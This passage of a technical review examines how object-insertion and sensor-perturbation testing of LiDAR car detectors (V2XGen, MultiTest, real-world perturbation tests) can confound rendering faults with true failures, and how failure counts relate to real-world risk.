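| 1 | 24.7 | 60 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 57 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 54 |

The rank correlation is −1, although the rendering did no harm. Differences between drives could have a similar effect. If one drive has many distant cars with few LiDAR points, its edited scans may be both harder for the detector and further from the reference data. Calculating the correlation separately for each drive and number of edits would remove both influences, but it would require computing FRD scores on smaller groups of scenes.

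The two datasets also complicate the correlations. V2XGen's average FRD values for V2V4Real drives are all higher than those for V2X-Real, and the systems tended to have a higher AP on V2V4Real too. For example, V2X-ViT scored 64.5 on randomly selected V2V4Real scenes and 36.5 on V2X-Real ones. Ranking the results from both datasets together should therefore push the correlation upwards, so the negative correlations for all six systems are surprising. Perhaps the correlation used different AP values, or the datasets were ranked separately. The paper reports the sign and significance of the correlations but not their size, so they are weak evidence for any explanation.

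When Guo and colleagues applied each kind of edit separately, insertion lowered AP the least and rotation the most. They attribute rotation's effect to unusual headings, which make cars harder to detect. Rotation also replaces a real car with a rendered one, but so do moving and resizing, which lowered AP less. That replacement therefore can't explain all of rotation's effect.

The small effect of insertion is mildly reassuring about rendering quality. But V2XGen's detectability filter has already removed inserted cars that no vehicle could detect on its own, and one missed car may barely change AP on a large dataset.

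### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most direct experiment would be to replace a real car with a rendered one in the same pose, so that only the car's appearance changes. V2XGen's resizing tool could do this with its scale factors set to 1. If a detector missed 2% of the real cars and 5% of similar rendered ones, rendering would account for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

Buburuzan and colleagues found that redrawing existing objects with MObI hardly changed a detector's mAP, but they did not search for harmful versions. This average result would understate the effect of a search for the worst cases. A better control would search over car models and sensor noise while keeping every car where a real one stood.

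Suppose an ordinary search finds missed cars in 40 of 200 scenes, and the search with fixed positions causes the detector to miss previously detected cars in 30 of 200. Appearance alone would then be enough to produce most of the failures. If the fixed-position search caused misses in only 5 scenes, the choice of position would matter much more. The rendered cars should match the originals in size and type, or a miss caused by an unusual body shape could be mistaken for a rendering effect.

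A second experiment would compare guided and random scenes with the same number of edits. Ideally, the inserted cars would also be at similar distances and equally hidden. People would inspect the scenes without knowing which method produced them. Even a small inspection could reveal a severe problem: in the example with 100 faulty scenes among 200, a sample of 40 guided scenes should contain about 20 faulty ones, while 40 random scenes would probably contain none. Close-ups of the inserted cars would work best, since people can easily overlook a fault in a full street scene.

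The strongest evidence would come from placing a real car or bin at the position the search found and recording it with the same kind of sensors. The recording vehicle can stand still, and bins are the easiest objects to use because one person can move them.

The street will have changed since the original recording, so the tester should first record it without the added object and check that the detector behaves as before. Rebuilding some scenes that the detector passed would also help, because poor rendering can make a car easier to detect as well as harder. If the tester rebuilt 20 randomly chosen failures and none recurred, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the failures found by the search would recur under these conditions.

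### From altered sensor data to a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did part of this work for a different kind of test. They altered camera images and LiDAR scans in 72 ways, such as adding noise, blur or artificial fog. They first applied the changes to recorded data, then applied the feasible ones to live sensor data from a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street.

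They used two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images. The other, Autoware Mini, groups LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them.

The tests on recordings only roughly predicted failures on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded images and the failure rate in the car was 0.56. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and the failure rate was 0.40. None of the five worst camera settings on recorded data was among the five worst on the road. For LiDAR, two of the five were.

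A corruption's effect on detection can differ greatly from its effect on driving. One way of thinning the point cloud removed 26% of the LiDAR detections on average, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. Impulse noise removed less than 4%, yet the car failed at all three severities. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that objects that briefly vanish and reappear can confuse the planner, and an average over a recording does not show this.

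The LiDAR results also show how much the choice of simulation matters. The next table lists the average share of detections that remained after adding simulated weather to recorded scans, and the average processing time per scan.

| Simulated weather | Method | Detections kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Physical model | 95.4% | 569 ms |
| Fog | Simplified model | 77.1% | 1.7 ms |
| Rain | Physical model | 95.8% | 851 ms |
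| Rain | Simplified model | 91.1% | 1.7 ms |
| Snow | Physical model 1 | 95.9% | 874 ms |
| Snow | Physical model 2 | 34.6% | 22 s |
| Snow | Simplified model | 89.4% | 1.6 ms |

The simplified models delete each point with a probability that grows with distance. A point at distance d survives with probability

P(d) = e^(−α · d)

where α sets the severity. They also add false points near the sensor to imitate reflections from raindrops or snowflakes.

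A search that could use either fog model would select the simplified one, because it causes about five times as many lost detections. The simplified model isn't necessarily less realistic, since the two models' severity levels may represent different amounts of fog. The failure rates of the two physical snow models differ even more, although both models come from the same library. Recordings in real fog and snow are needed to tell which of these failure rates are realistic.

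The study is also a limited guide to object insertion because it altered sensor readings instead of adding cars, and because Autoware Mini finds objects by grouping nearby points rather than with a neural network like those in the MultiTest and V2XGen experiments. Although the real car makes the driving realistic, it doesn't make the artificial fog more realistic.

### The case for unrealistic tests

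Gao and colleagues doubt that failures caused by changes such as artificial noise can help developers understand real risks, because these changes may never occur naturally. Riccio and Tonella similarly consider small pixel changes more relevant to security, where an attacker might make them on purpose, than to testing whether a system does its job.

But an unrealistic test can reveal how a detector works. Rosenfeld and colleagues' unlikely elephant in a living room helped show that an object can change a detector's output for other objects it doesn't touch. A developer can then look for the same effect with ordinary cars. A floating car could show whether a detector relies on the road beneath a vehicle to recognise it.

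Fast, crude tests can also select scenes for slower, realistic ones. Suppose a crude test takes 0.1 seconds and a realistic one takes 30 seconds. Running 10,000 crude tests takes 17 minutes, and repeating the 200 worst with realistic rendering takes another 100 minutes. Running all 10,000 with realistic rendering would take 83 hours. Selecting scenes this way misses any failure that appears only with realistic rendering, so the tester should also run a random sample of the other scenes with realistic rendering.

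Unrealistic data can also be useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera-based driving network on its original images plus an altered copy of each. They then tested both versions in drives on a wet road, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and in glaring sun. The retrained network completed all 12 drives, and the original completed one. Many of the training alterations were simple effects that did not closely resemble these conditions.

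The alterations may not explain all of the improvement. The retrained network had seen about twice as many images, and it was not compared with a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The retrained network also drove slightly more accurately in normal conditions. Both versions trained and drove on the same street, though in different seasons. Even so, the difference between 12 and one is large enough to suggest that training data doesn't have to look real to help.

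### What failure counts say about real-world risk

A count of failures from a guided search doesn't show how often a vehicle would fail, because the search visits difficult scenes more often than traffic does. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · fail(x)

where the sum runs over all possible scenes and fail(x) is 1 if the detector fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The search supplies examples for which fail(x) is 1, but not their probabilities.

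If a tester deliberately oversamples difficult scenes and knows by how much, they can correct for it. For example, if scenes with a partly hidden car make up 4% of real traffic but 400 of 1,000 tests, they are oversampled by a factor of ten.

| Type of scene | Share of traffic | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden car | 4% | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| All others | 96% | 600 | 6 | 1% |

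The raw failure rate is 106 out of 1,000, or 10.6%. Weighting each type by its share of traffic gives 0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 2%. This weighting works only if the tests within each type are a random sample of what occurs in traffic. MultiTest and V2XGen keep scenes because the detector did badly on them, so the weighting can't correct their failure counts.

Other search methods aim to estimate the probability of failure directly. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fit a statistical model to earlier test results and use it to predict where the system will fail. Combined with a model of how often each situation occurs, such predictions can estimate the failure rate with far fewer tests than random sampling needs.

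Rendering faults also limit the accuracy of these estimates, even when p(x) is perfect and the tester does not select scenes for failure. Suppose the detector truly fails in 0.1% of scenes, but rendering faults cause failures in another 1%. In 10,000 random tests, the tester sees about 110 failures and estimates a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

To subtract the failures caused by the renderer, the tester would have to measure them separately, for instance by replacing detected cars with rendered ones in the same pose. If 10,000 such tests gave 100 failures, the difference would be 10 with a standard error of about 14, so the tester couldn't distinguish the true failure rate from zero. Measuring that rate would take far more tests, a renderer with many fewer faults, or recordings of real scenes.
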